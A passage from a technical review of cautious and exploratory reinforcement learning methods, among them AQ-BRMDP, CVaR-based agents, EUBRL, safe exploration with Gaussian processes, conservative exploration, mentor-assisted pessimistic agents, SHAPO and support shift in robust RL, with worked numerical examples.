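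The regret bound is too loose to be useful for runs of this length. Rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10 in value per step, or 45,000 over 4,500 steps. With the explicit constants from the proof, the δ term alone is about 7.3 million for six-state RiverSwim, and about 420,000 even with δ = 0.29. The case for the cautious version of the algorithm therefore depends on the experiments.

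Song and colleagues also varied δ on a FrozenLake task without the risky shortcut. Averaged over 100 runs, the final regret was 297.2 for δ = 5, 291.4 for δ = 10 and 287.8 for δ = 15, so more caution was slightly better, but the exact value made little difference in that range. However, even δ = 5 is 40 times the 0.125 that the theory suggests for a task of this size, and the study did not include RiverSwim, where too much caution does the most damage.

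### RiverSwim

The main experiments compare AQ-BRMDP with agents that keep α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and with a version of posterior sampling that uses the same pseudo-episodes. All results are averages over 100 runs.

In RiverSwim, moving left always succeeds, while moving right towards the large reward is uncertain. AQ-BRMDP had lower regret than posterior sampling with both six and ten states. Its reward rose earlier, and it spent more time near the far end, especially in the ten-state version. The fixed quantile of 0.1 failed with six states, and all three fixed quantiles failed with ten.

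The Dirichlet belief helps to explain these results. Suppose that only the far end has any value and that the agent has never tried a certain action. Its backup then depends on the quantile of the probability that the action leads straight to the far end:

| Quantile | 6 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.97 | 50% | 32% |

The average estimates are 17 and 10 percent, so even the median is somewhat pessimistic. Going right is also worth less with ten states, because the reward is nine moves away instead of five. At γ = 0.9, the extra distance alone reduces the reward's present value from 59 to 39 percent of the full amount. Song and colleagues do not explain why α = 0.5 fails with ten states, but these two effects probably contribute. In the six-state task, AQ-BRMDP gives an untried pair a quantile of about 0.97 after 1,000 steps, which favors trying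 the action much more strongly than the median does.

### FrozenLake with a risky shortcut

In the other task, exploration risks long delays. The agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice to reach a goal with a reward of 1. A move goes in the intended direction only half the time and sideways otherwise. Four squares are holes, and an agent in a hole gets out with probability 0.2 per step, which takes five steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.8, a hole reduces the value of later rewards to 44 percent, while an ordinary step reduces it to 80 percent.

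Song and colleagues added a shortcut to this grid. One action skips a square on the way to the goal if it succeeds, but drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in the other. The agent starts with the same uniform prior for this action as for every other. That prior counts as one imaginary observation of each of the 16 squares, so the estimates change slowly. After ten attempts with seven falls, the estimated probability of falling is only 8/26, or 31 percent.

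Posterior sampling did worst in both versions. Song and colleagues attribute this to samples that make the shortcut look safer than it is, so that the agent keeps trying it. AQ-BRMDP and all three fixed quantiles had lower true regret. Among the fixed quantiles, the moderately cautious 0.3 was the best setting. It generally did better than 0.5 and sometimes better than 0.1.

AQ-BRMDP also had lower robust regret than posterior sampling, though this is less impressive because the benchmark uses a quantile of 0.2, the same value AQ-BRMDP keeps for well-visited pairs. Song and colleagues also estimated the value each policy would exceed with 90 percent probability according to the agent's posterior, by evaluating the policy under 147 sampled kernels. AQ-BRMDP generally scored highest. Since each agent had its own posterior, the score reflects both how good the policy was and how much the agent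 had learned.

### Why the order reverses

Higher fixed quantiles did better in six-state RiverSwim, while the 0.3 quantile generally beat 0.5 in FrozenLake. In RiverSwim, the action the agent is uncertain about is the right one. The agent risks little by trying it, because it gives up a reward of about 0.005 per step and can always go back. A pessimistic agent undervalues the action and misses the large reward for the rest of the run. In FrozenLake, the uncertain shortcut is bad and each fall loses a lot of reward, so the same undervaluation usually leads to the right choice.

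The two environments also differ in how much a cautious agent learns without trying to. In RiverSwim, it can stay at the start indefinitely by moving left, and it then learns nothing about the rest of the river. In FrozenLake, slips carry the agent to squares it did not choose, and after reaching the goal it restarts on a random square that is neither a hole nor the goal. It therefore collects varied data however cautious it is, which makes a self-confirming trap less likely. FrozenLake shows that caution can help when random transitions provide some of the exploration, but not how caution would perform where mistakes are serious and the agent has no such help.

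AQ-BRMDP did well in both tasks with nearly the same settings, which no fixed quantile did. Song and colleagues also tested it on a FrozenLake with continuous positions, using a neural network to estimate the values. Visit counts don't work with continuous positions, so they used the inverse of the posterior uncertainty about each action's value instead. AQ-BRMDP again had lower regret than posterior sampling, but took 21.2 minutes per run compared with 5.5 for posterior sampling. This was a much easier learning problem than one with an unrestricted kernel, because the agent knew the form of the dynamics and had to estimate only the slip probabilities, the chance of leaving a hole and the range of step lengths.

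### A robust agent with random exploration

The earlier *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2019) keeps worst-case planning and adds exploration separately. The agent again has a Dirichlet posterior for each state-action pair. It uses the posterior means as the nominal kernel and plans for the worst kernel within a fixed distance of it. As data arrive, the uncertainty set moves but does not shrink. Derman and colleagues keep the radius fixed because it would be hard to optimise while the nominal kernel keeps changing. A fixed radius also suits their aim of protecting the agent when the dynamics change.

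The agent explores according to how uncertain it is about the robust values themselves. Derman and colleagues prove that an upper bound w on the variance of these values satisfies a recursion much like a Bellman equation:

w(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² × (expected w at the next state and action)

Here ν(s,a) is the uncertainty from the state-action pair itself and is at most a constant divided by the number of visits to that pair. The expectation uses the average worst-case kernel. Because uncertainty about later states propagates to earlier ones, the agent can be led to try an action that reaches unfamiliar states several steps later. The proof assumes that the agent cannot return to the same state within an episode.

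The agent adds random noise with variance w to each robust value and takes the action with the highest result. Suppose the robust values of actions A and B are 9.94 and 9.66, as for the agent with α = 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. The agent then chooses B about 29 percent of the time, but would never choose it without noise. The noise for B shrinks as visits to B accumulate, and the agent settles on the robust policy.

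For larger problems, Derman and colleagues built DQN-URBE, a version that uses a neural network. Its uncertainty set is a fixed list of possible models, and a second output of the network estimates w. They compared it with an ordinary network, a robust one without the exploration term, and one with exploration but no robustness.

In a grid task, a rover has to reach the opposite corner within 200 steps, and each move towards the goal can end in failure. The agents trained with a failure probability of 0.005, and the robust ones prepared for 15 probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robust agent without exploration never reached the goal, even at the training probability of 0.005. This is understandable because the highest of 15 such draws averages about 0.94, which makes crossing the grid practically impossible. The agent that explored but was not robust did well at 0.005 but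 fell below the robust agent once the failure probability exceeded 0.2. DQN-URBE reached the goal, and its performance dropped less as failures became more common.

Exploration may not explain this result. With a fixed uncertainty set, more data can improve the estimate of the robust policy, but it does not change which policy is robust. If standing still is the best response to a failure probability of 0.94, a robust agent that explores should eventually learn to stand still too. DQN-URBE may have done better because noise or errors in the network moved it away from the worst-case policy. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the network version violates several assumptions of their theory and describe it as a heuristic.

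Another experiment tests adaptation more directly by having the agent balance a pole on a cart while the pole's length changes from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. DQN-URBE learned more slowly at first but recovered after the change and reached the maximum reward. The robust agent without exploration did not return to its best performance. An agent that has settled into cautious behaviour visits only a narrow range of states, so it has little data from which to learn new dynamics.

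### Averaging over the worst part of the posterior

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses the same kind of posterior and backup as AQ-BRMDP but replaces the quantile with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes. At a risk level of 0.9, for example, the agent averages over the worst 10 percent of the posterior, and at 0 it averages over all of it.

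Wang and Zhou prove that the resulting value has a downward bias that shrinks as 1/√N. At a risk level of 0.9, one backup subtracts about 1.75 standard errors on average, compared with 1.28 for the 0.1-quantile, because CVaR averages the outcomes below the quantile. This lowers A's score to 9.91 and B's to 9.42.

A high quantile turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus, which encourages exploration. CVaR cannot do this because it never exceeds the average, so even the least cautious CVaR agent is only risk-neutral. In the example with the harmless probe and two equally likely kernels, a risk-neutral agent still chooses the safe action, so no risk level makes a CVaR agent explore.

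Wang and Zhou's agent therefore explores through randomness in its CVaR estimate, which it computes from a limited number of posterior samples. It uses more samples at higher risk levels. With a single sample, there is nothing to average, so the method becomes ordinary posterior sampling. Adding samples makes the estimate less random and the agent more consistently cautious. Wang and Zhou prove that regret grows more slowly than time.

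Song and colleagues, however, say that the regret analysis also relies on an extra bonus for rarely visited pairs. They object that such a bonus is largest early in learning, when they want the agent to be cautious. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to AQ-BRMDP with δ = 1/√(SA), which also starts out optimistic.

An agent using CVaR can account for future learning if it applies CVaR to the whole plan instead of to each backup. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive process, where the agent's belief is part of the state. In the probe example, probing gives a total return of 8.1 or 4.5 with equal probability, while playing safe gives a certain 5. An agent that averages over the worst 10 percent of outcomes still plays safe, but one that averages over the worst 60 percent probes.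 A mildly cautious agent can therefore escape the trap without a bonus if it accounts for what it will learn.

This approach has two drawbacks for Song and colleagues' purpose. It makes the agent averse to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the agent stays somewhat cautious even when it knows the environment perfectly. It is also hard to compute. Rigter and colleagues treat the problem as a two-player game and solve it approximately with tree search.

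### Exploring where uncertainty is highest

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, propose an algorithm that is meant only to explore efficiently. The agent has a posterior over rewards as well as transitions and plans with the average transition probabilities. It replaces the reward of each action with

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E

where E is the epistemic uncertainty about the action and P is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent knows little, it mostly seeks uncertainty, and as it learns, it relies more on the estimated reward.

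Unlike an agent with an ordinary bonus, an EUBRL agent gives less weight to reward estimates it has little reason to trust. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.8 and 0 after four trials each, and E is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials. Then E and P are both 0.5. Adding an ordinary bonus of 0.5 gives scores of 1.3 and 0.5, which still differ by 0.8. EUBRL gives scores of 0.65 and 0.25, which differ by 0.4. After 100 trials each, with the same estimates, the EUBRL scores differ by 0.72, close to the full 0.8. Ma and Lee argue that this weighting prevents early errors in the reward estimates from misleading the agent.

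Ma and Lee prove a regret bound whose main term is √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate when T is large, and it is lower than the bound for AQ-BRMDP by a factor of about 3 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. It is also a stronger type of guarantee, because it holds with high probability in each environment, not just on average over the prior. They also bound the number of steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one, again at nearly the best possible rate.

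On small standard tests, EUBRL did about as well as the best existing methods. In the five-state Chain task, it earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,465 for the next best method, 3,158 for posterior sampling, and 3,078 for a planner that used the posterior averages without a bonus. In the Loop task, the same planner earned only 233, compared with EUBRL's 395. This supports the conclusion from RiverSwim that removing pessimism is not always enough.

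EUBRL's advantage was clearer on larger problems. Ma and Lee designed one of them, LazyChain, around a safe action. The agent starts in the middle of a chain and can move or do nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0. Each move gives −1 until the agent reaches an end, N steps away, where the reward is N − 1 on the left and 2N − 1 on the right. Walking straight to the left end brings a total of zero, the same as doing nothing, while walking straight to the right end brings N. In results averaged over 20 runs, EUBRL solved this task more reliably and in fewer steps than the other methods, even when the transitions were very noisy.

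EUBRL explores most when its uncertainty is highest, which is when Song and colleagues want the agent to be most careful. Ma and Lee do not try to limit early losses, and none of their tests includes a mistake as damaging as taking the shortcut in FrozenLake. The results therefore do not show which approach would be better where both early safety and later exploration matter.

EUBRL can also get stuck on a worse action if its prior is wrong and confident. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two actions in which the prior favours the worse one and leaves little uncertainty about either. With high probability, the agent then makes the wrong choice an unlimited number of times, because low uncertainty gives it little reason to explore. AQ-BRMDP is partly protected because it raises the quantile of a neglected action even when the posterior is narrow. The agent eventually tries that action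 again if the prior does not rule out that it is better, but with a very confident prior this could take far longer than any practical run.

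## Caution for safety limits, optimism for gathering information

AQ-BRMDP uses one number, the quantile, to control both how much danger the agent accepts and how much it explores. As a result, it eventually allows both the harmless probe in Song and colleagues' first example and the irreversible risky action in their second. Other designs separate the two decisions by using pessimism to limit what the agent may do and optimism to steer it, within those limits, towards what it does not yet know.

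Suppose the agent must never enter a final state whose reward is zero or negative. The probe is safe under both kernels, because the agent can play safe forever in either test state. The probe is also informative, so the agent tries it immediately. If the agent reaches the green state, it can rule out the bad kernel, and the gamble becomes safe too. The risky action in the second example breaks the rule under the bad kernel, so the agent never takes it, no matter how likely the good kernel is. The rule permits the probe but not the risky action because it depends on what could happen after each action.

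### Safe under every plausible model

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for systems with continuous states and control inputs, such as drones and cars. The next state is f(x, u) plus bounded noise, where x is the current state, u is the input and f is unknown. The agent knows its constraints, such as the edges of a race track, but has to learn f in a single run without resets.

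It does so with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate of f and a standard deviation at every point. All functions within a certain number of standard deviations of the estimate count as plausible. They form a band around the estimate, and its width w at a point measures how much the agent still has to learn there.

The agent starts in a known safe set, where a known backup policy can keep it indefinitely. It considers only plans that satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under every plausible model and all possible noise. Among these, it looks for a plan that passes through a point of high uncertainty under at least one plausible model. It carries out the plan, updates the set of plausible models and plans again, until no such plan is left.

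### Why either outcome brings information

The optimistic model may be wrong, so the agent may never reach its target point. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it still gets useful data. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the agent passes near the uncertain point. The width w changes only gradually between neighbouring points, so w is large on the real path too. If the real path moves away from the plan, the real system must have departed from the optimistic model at some earlier step. The real system and the model both lie inside the band, so they can differ substantially only where the band is wide, and the agent has taken a measurement there.

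For this to work, the planned point must be more uncertain than the measurement that the agent is sure to get. If the agent is to measure at least one point with a width of ε_c or more, the width at the planned point must be at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w × (ε_c + η) × Σ over k = 0, …, H−1 of (L + L_w)^k

Here η is the largest possible noise and H is the number of steps in the plan. L limits how much the distance between two states can grow in one step, and L_w limits how fast w changes from point to point. With no noise, L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and H = 10, the planned point must be 2.6 times as uncertain as the guaranteed measurement. With 31 steps, the horizon in the experiments, the factor is 19, or 143 if L is 1.1. In systems where small deviations grow, the guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with the length of the plan.

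### What the guarantee needs and what it leaves unexplored

With high probability, the agent never violates a constraint and finishes exploring after a limited number of rounds. For common smooth models, this number grows as 1/ε_c², ignoring logarithms, so halving the tolerance ε_c takes about four times as many rounds. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements that any method needs. For one standard kernel (the function that sets how smooth f is assumed to be in the Gaussian process model), the two bounds match apart from a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy, but this factor can be large. For a drone with a six-dimensional state, it is the ninth power of log(1/ε), or about 900,000 at ε = 0.01.

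The safety guarantee requires calibrated error bounds, meaning the true f must lie inside the band everywhere and at all times. To compute such a band, the designer must know an upper limit on how irregular f can be. If the designer sets this limit too low, the agent may judge a dangerous plan safe. The guarantee also requires that the agent can steer between any two states in the safe set under every plausible model. The theorem doesn't cover Song and colleagues' examples, which illustrate the rule, because the agent in them cannot return from a test state.

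Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent may miss safe plans that it could reach only through unsafe ones. Suppose a car can clear a gap at high speed but would fall in at any lower speed, so that every plan between stopping short of the gap and jumping it is unsafe. The guarantee covers only plans that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so it does not cover the jump. Unless data from ordinary driving narrow the band enough to prove the jump safe, the agent will never try it and so will never find out that it is safe. The designer accepts this limitation in exchange for safety.

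Learning everything within safe reach would also waste time if the task requires only part of it. Prajapat and colleagues' practical algorithm, SageDynX, therefore stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the highest reward possible under any plausible model. Until then, it keeps a safe way back but does not return after each measurement.

In simulation, SageDynX controlled a drone that had to trace a heart-shaped path and a car that had to follow a race track, with ten random seeds each. One comparison method never updated its model. Another explored for the first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before starting the task. SageDynX had about a tenth of their regret, defined here as the distance from the position of an agent that knew the dynamics. The comparison with the two-stage method is a little unfair, since that method ignores the task while exploring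 and so falls behind by design.

The simulated drone and car never violated a constraint, but the theorem does not cover these runs. Checking every plausible model takes too much computation, so the planner checked 15 sampled ones. The theory requires an extra safety margin when models are sampled. Prajapat and colleagues left it out and chose the number of samples by trial instead. The agent also began with some data and a short list of possible terms for the dynamics, nine for the car and 21 for the drone, which makes learning much easier than it would be for an arbitrary f.

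### Spending a budget earned with a baseline

Conservative exploration limits the total reward lost while learning instead of forbidding particular states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a company already has a policy that works reasonably well. The learning agent's expected total reward must never fall more than a chosen percentage below what this baseline would have earned by the same time.

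The agent can therefore use reward above the required minimum to offset the loss from an experiment. In Song and colleagues' first example, suppose the baseline is the safe action, with a reward of 0.5 per step, and the permitted loss is 10 percent. The agent must average at least 0.45, so each safe step earns 0.05 more than the minimum. The probe earns nothing for one step, which is 0.45 less than the minimum, so the agent can try it after nine safe steps. Unlike the agent with a fixed quantile, it can do so without first estimating that the probe will increase its total reward.

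Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, computes an optimistic policy as UCRL2 does. It then estimates that policy's reward pessimistically, using the worst plausible kernel. If the budget covers the possible loss, the agent follows the optimistic policy for an episode. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. Data from baseline episodes also improve the model, so later estimates are less pessimistic.

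Regret still grows only as √T over T steps, the same rate as for UCRL2. The agent may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that also grows as √T, whereas in bandits a constant number is enough. This is partly because an experiment can leave the agent in a bad state, where even the baseline earns less than usual for a while.

In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met its constraint, while UCRL2 often violated it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when the permitted loss was small. CUCRL2 took longer to approach the best policy. This problem favored caution because the baseline already earned 94 percent as much as the best policy, so the agent had little to gain by exploring quickly.

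*Conservative exploration* differs from solving a constrained Markov decision process, in which the final policy must keep some cost below a limit. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that the baseline rule constrains the learning algorithm and leaves the best policy unchanged. Conservative exploration also differs from Prajapat and colleagues' rule, since an agent with a large budget may do something quite harmful as long as the total stays high enough. CUCRL2 checks the budget only up to the end of the next episode, so it could even allow an action with permanent consequences. Garcelon and colleagues exclude such actions by assuming that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. They leave open whether conservative exploration without episodes needs this assumption.

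### A mentor in place of curiosity

Both designs require someone to specify in advance what counts as bad, either as a constraint or as a loss of reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, want an agent to avoid failures that its designers cannot describe. They object that the robust planning of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui assumes that transition probabilities are approximately known for all states and actions. Someone must already have explored to learn these probabilities, and must have observed the failures that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

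If nobody has tried an action, a robust planner can include every possible distribution over next states in that action's uncertainty set, and its robust values will still be valid lower bounds. But the planner will usually avoid such actions, so a robust policy that performs well depends on earlier exploration. The planner also needs a complete list of states, so it can't account for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

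Cohen and Hutter's agent has a prior over a very large collection of world-models, whose predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. It selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. If four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent and β is 0.95, it selects the first three. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over the selected models.

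A pessimistic agent would seldom explore, so at each step it may ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose the action. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy from its posteriors, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if its pessimistic value is zero. The agent thus uses posterior sampling to decide when to ask for help, rather than to choose experiments.

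In Song and colleagues' first example, let the two kernels be equally likely. Suppose that the agent also considers two mentors equally likely, one who probes and acts on the result and one who always plays safe. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.5, and the probing mentor would get 0.81 under the good kernel. The agent draws this combination a quarter of the time, and it then asks if the random amount is below 0.31. If that amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks at about 4 percent of steps. A mentor who probes will reveal the kernel. A mentor who plays safe reveals only that they play safe, and the agent stops asking and never learns the kernel. (Cohen and Hutter require all actual rewards to be slightly above zero, which would change these numbers very little.)

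Both outcomes satisfy the performance theorem, which states that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero over time. The agent therefore relies on the mentor, instead of its own curiosity, to explore, but the theorem guarantees only that it learns enough to do as well as the mentor.

The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. For any such event, there is a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so if β is high enough, this model stays among those the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

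Let w be the prior probability of the twin. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) / w. With w = 0.001, β must be 99.999 percent to bring this bound down to 1 percent. The twin works like the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that here the untested threat keeps the agent from causing a disaster.

The protection applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, so the mentor has to be the first to use a better method. If rewards continue afterwards, the agent can discard the twin and use the method itself. The mentor must be trustworthy, since the theorem does not rule out disasters that the mentor causes. But the mentor does not need to be able to recognise danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter argue that acting safely is easier than recognising danger, because a person may avoid a complicated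 sequence of harmful actions without being able to spot it.

An agent that only imitated the mentor might do about as well. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent can do better in one small example, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent chooses the higher reward more than half the time in the long run. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that people often miss patterns that even a very cautious observer could rely on. Exact computation is also infeasible for rich collections of models, and the theorems don't limit how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how often it asks for help.

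Later work addresses the last problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Both its regret and the number of times it asks a mentor for help grow more slowly than time. The agent has to transfer what it learns between similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) formalizes an assumption of this kind, that the mentor's action for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. The agent then needs less help from the mentor, but it needs a good measure of similarity. If a safe state and a dangerous one look alike to the agent, it may copy the wrong action.

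### Pessimism about the agent's own policy

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the actor chooses the actions, and another, the critic, usually estimates their value. Most cautious methods deal with uncertainty in the critic, but *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the actor. Before each update, the algorithm finds a small change to the actor's parameters that makes the policy worse while keeping the change in its behaviour within a limit δ. It then calculates the direction of improvement at this worse policy and applies it to the original one.

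If the uncertainty about the parameters is roughly normal, the worse policy is the most likely one whose performance lies at the α-quantile. The limit is then δ = z_α² / (2n), where n is the number of independent samples used for the estimate. The procedure therefore has the same form as the quantile backup, with uncertainty about the actor in place of uncertainty about the kernel.

The effect is greatest for rare actions. Suppose the actor draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution and δ is 0.005. For an action three standard deviations from the mean, Mani and colleagues' formula makes the update about 30 percent larger if the action turned out badly and 24 percent smaller if it turned out well. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, the update changes by about 1 percent in either case.

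Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. In two Safety Gym tasks, an agent had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In two others, simulated robots called Ant and Walker2d had to run without falling. Training took 10 million steps for the first pair and 5 million for the second, with five random seeds. SHAPO reduced unsafe behaviour, increased the reward, or did both in every task. It also made episodes with very high levels of unsafe behaviour less common. On one task, SHAPO raised the training time from 85 to 100 minutes.

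Further tests suggest that pessimism about the actor matters most. Applying a similar adjustment only to the critic did not make exploration safer and could increase the cost. SHAPO brought little benefit on HalfCheetah, a running task in which the robot cannot fail by falling. The comparisons somewhat favour SHAPO, though, because Mani and colleagues tuned its two extra settings for these tasks while keeping the original methods' settings fixed.

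Mani and colleagues usually kept δ constant, which under their formula makes the agent more pessimistic as data accumulate. At δ = 0.0001, their most common choice, α is 0.1 after about 8,200 independent samples. If all 10 million steps counted as independent, the worse policy would lie 45 standard deviations below the average, which no longer makes sense as a quantile. They acknowledge that the effective number of samples is unknown. They defend growing pessimism by arguing that strong early caution would suppress exploration, whereas Song and colleagues want caution to be strongest early. A version with constant α, in which δ shrinks as data arrive, also beat the original method.

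SHAPO does not guarantee safety during training or direct the agent towards informative states. It explores through the randomness in the actor's choices, and it learns less from rare actions that turn out well. This could slow learning on tasks where success depends on such actions, and Mani and colleagues did not test a hard-exploration problem.

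## States that the worst case visits and training does not

In the cases so far, the agent could usually have reduced its uncertainty by collecting more data, even when caution kept it from doing so. When the policy must be robust to a changed deployment environment, the agent may be unable to collect the data it needs, because the worst-case transition kernel may lead to states that training never reaches. Lu and colleagues call this problem support shift (a distribution's support is the set of outcomes with positive probability) and prove that it can make the best robust policy impossible to learn.

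### Two actions the agent cannot compare

The proof uses a problem with a good state, where the reward is 1 per step, and a bad state, where it is 0. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, both actions in the good state lead back to it. In the bad state at the second step, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which of these actions is better. The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius ρ around each next-state distribution, so the worst kernel can move the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ.

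With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the robust values are as follows:

- At the third step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
- At the second step, the good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9. The bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the right action and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 with the wrong one.
- At the first step, the good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 with the right action in the bad state, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.72 with the wrong one.

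The wrong action therefore lowers robust value by ρ(p − q) = 0.07 per episode. But every training episode stays in the good state and gives a total reward of 3, whatever the agent does. The data are the same in both versions, so the agent can only guess which action is right.

An agent that chooses by a coin flip loses 0.035 per episode in either version. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss in both versions, because a policy that favours one action does better in one version and worse in the other. After K episodes, robust regret is at least ρ(p − q)K/2 in at least one version, or 35 after 1,000 episodes. Lu and colleagues then join H copies of the problem end to end, which gives the agent H such choices per episode and raises the lower bound to order ρHK. Both bounds grow in proportion to K, so longer training does not reduce the average loss per episode.

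The loss is only 2.5 percent of the robust value in this example. In general it depends on how likely the worst case is to reach the unseen state and how much the choice there matters, so it could be much larger where a wrong action does serious damage.

A generative model removes the difficulty by returning a sample of the next state for any state, action and step the learner queries. In the example, querying each action five times in the bad state is enough to give a 99 percent chance that the better action reaches the good state more often in the samples. Earlier theory of robust reinforcement learning mostly assumed a generative model, or an offline dataset that already covered the states the worst case visits, so the problem did not arise. A simulator offers the same access as a generative model if its user can start it in any state, but training on a real robot or in a real warehouse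 usually does not.

### Why curiosity does not help

An agent in a self-confirming trap could get the missing data by choosing another action. In Lu and colleagues' example, however, neither action in the good state leads to the bad state, so even an agent that acted only to gain information would learn nothing about the bad state.

The exploration methods from earlier sections all fail for this reason. R-max would favour both untried actions in the bad state but never reach that state to try them. Posterior sampling would draw one of the two versions with equal probability in each episode. A mentor who took over during training would also stay in the good state.

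Every policy earns the maximum of 3 in training, so ordinary regret is zero from the first episode on. The loss appears only if the environment changes. An agent that kept learning after deployment could fix the mistake fairly quickly, since the worst kernel would take it to the bad state at the second step in one episode out of ten. The lower bound applies to policies that the agent has to learn from training data alone.

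Giving the agent a tiny chance of reaching the bad state during training does not help much. Lu and colleagues consider a chance of 2^−H per step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 30 steps, the agent would visit the state on average once every 36 million episodes or so, and each additional step nearly doubles that number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a rare state hardly affects the value of a policy, so the agent can ignore it. In the robust problem, ρ sets the state's weight and stays at 0.1 however rare the state is in training.

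### A worst state that needs no data

Lu and colleagues show that the agent can learn efficiently if some state has a robust value of zero even under the best policy. They call this condition vanishing minimal value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so zero is the lowest possible value. The original example violates the condition, because the bad state is worth 0.8 at the second step.

The simplest way to satisfy the vanishing minimal value condition is to have a fail-state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. The condition is slightly more general than this. For instance, a state that gives no reward may lead to a rewarding state with probability exactly ρ. The agent can leave the first state in training, but the worst-case kernel reduces that probability to zero, so the state's robust value is still zero.

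The condition works because the worst kernel in a total-variation ball sends probability ρ to the state with the lowest value. If that is a fail-state, the agent needs no data about it, since nothing it does there matters. The rest of the calculation uses only transitions that occur in training. Suppose the machine from the first section could also end up as scrap, with a value of 0, although this never happens in training. With next-state values of 100 and 50 and ρ = 0.1, the worst average for running fast is

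0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 80

The same number comes from

0.9 × (0.778 × 100 + 0.222 × 50) = 80

where the bracket is the worst average when no transition can become more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as likely as in training. Lu and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree when the lowest value is zero.

Adding a fail-state to the original example makes the worst kernel send the agent there instead of to the bad state. The starting state is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 whichever action the agent would take in the bad state. The agent still has not learned which action is right in the bad state, so it will have to guess if it reaches that state in deployment.

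*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) points out that adding an isolated fail-state does not affect the optimal policy or its value in the training environment. Adding one can still change the robust problem, as the drop from 2.79 to 2.71 shows. A designer should therefore add a fail-state only if that kind of failure could occur in deployment.

In a real task, the condition holds only if the worst outcome is a complete loss of future reward. This fits a robot that breaks when it falls, and many tasks that give reward only at a goal, since the agent may start too far away to reach the goal in time. It does not fit the original machine example, where a broken machine can return to work and keeps a positive robust value.

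Lu and colleagues apply the condition to a warehouse that must order stock while demand may shift. In their model, if unfilled orders exceed a threshold, the warehouse enters a fail-state and incurs the maximum cost for the rest of the episode. They describe the fail-state as a conservative simplification. A real warehouse would probably recover after a few expensive weeks, so the resulting policy may be too careful near the threshold.

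### Limits on how much likelier a transition can become

A designer can instead choose an uncertainty set that excludes unseen transitions. In one such set, no transition can become more than 1/ρ′ times as likely as in training, where ρ′ is between 0 and 1, so a transition with probability zero in training keeps probability zero. Under this set, the agent in Lu and colleagues' example always stays in the good state, and both policies have a robust value of 3.

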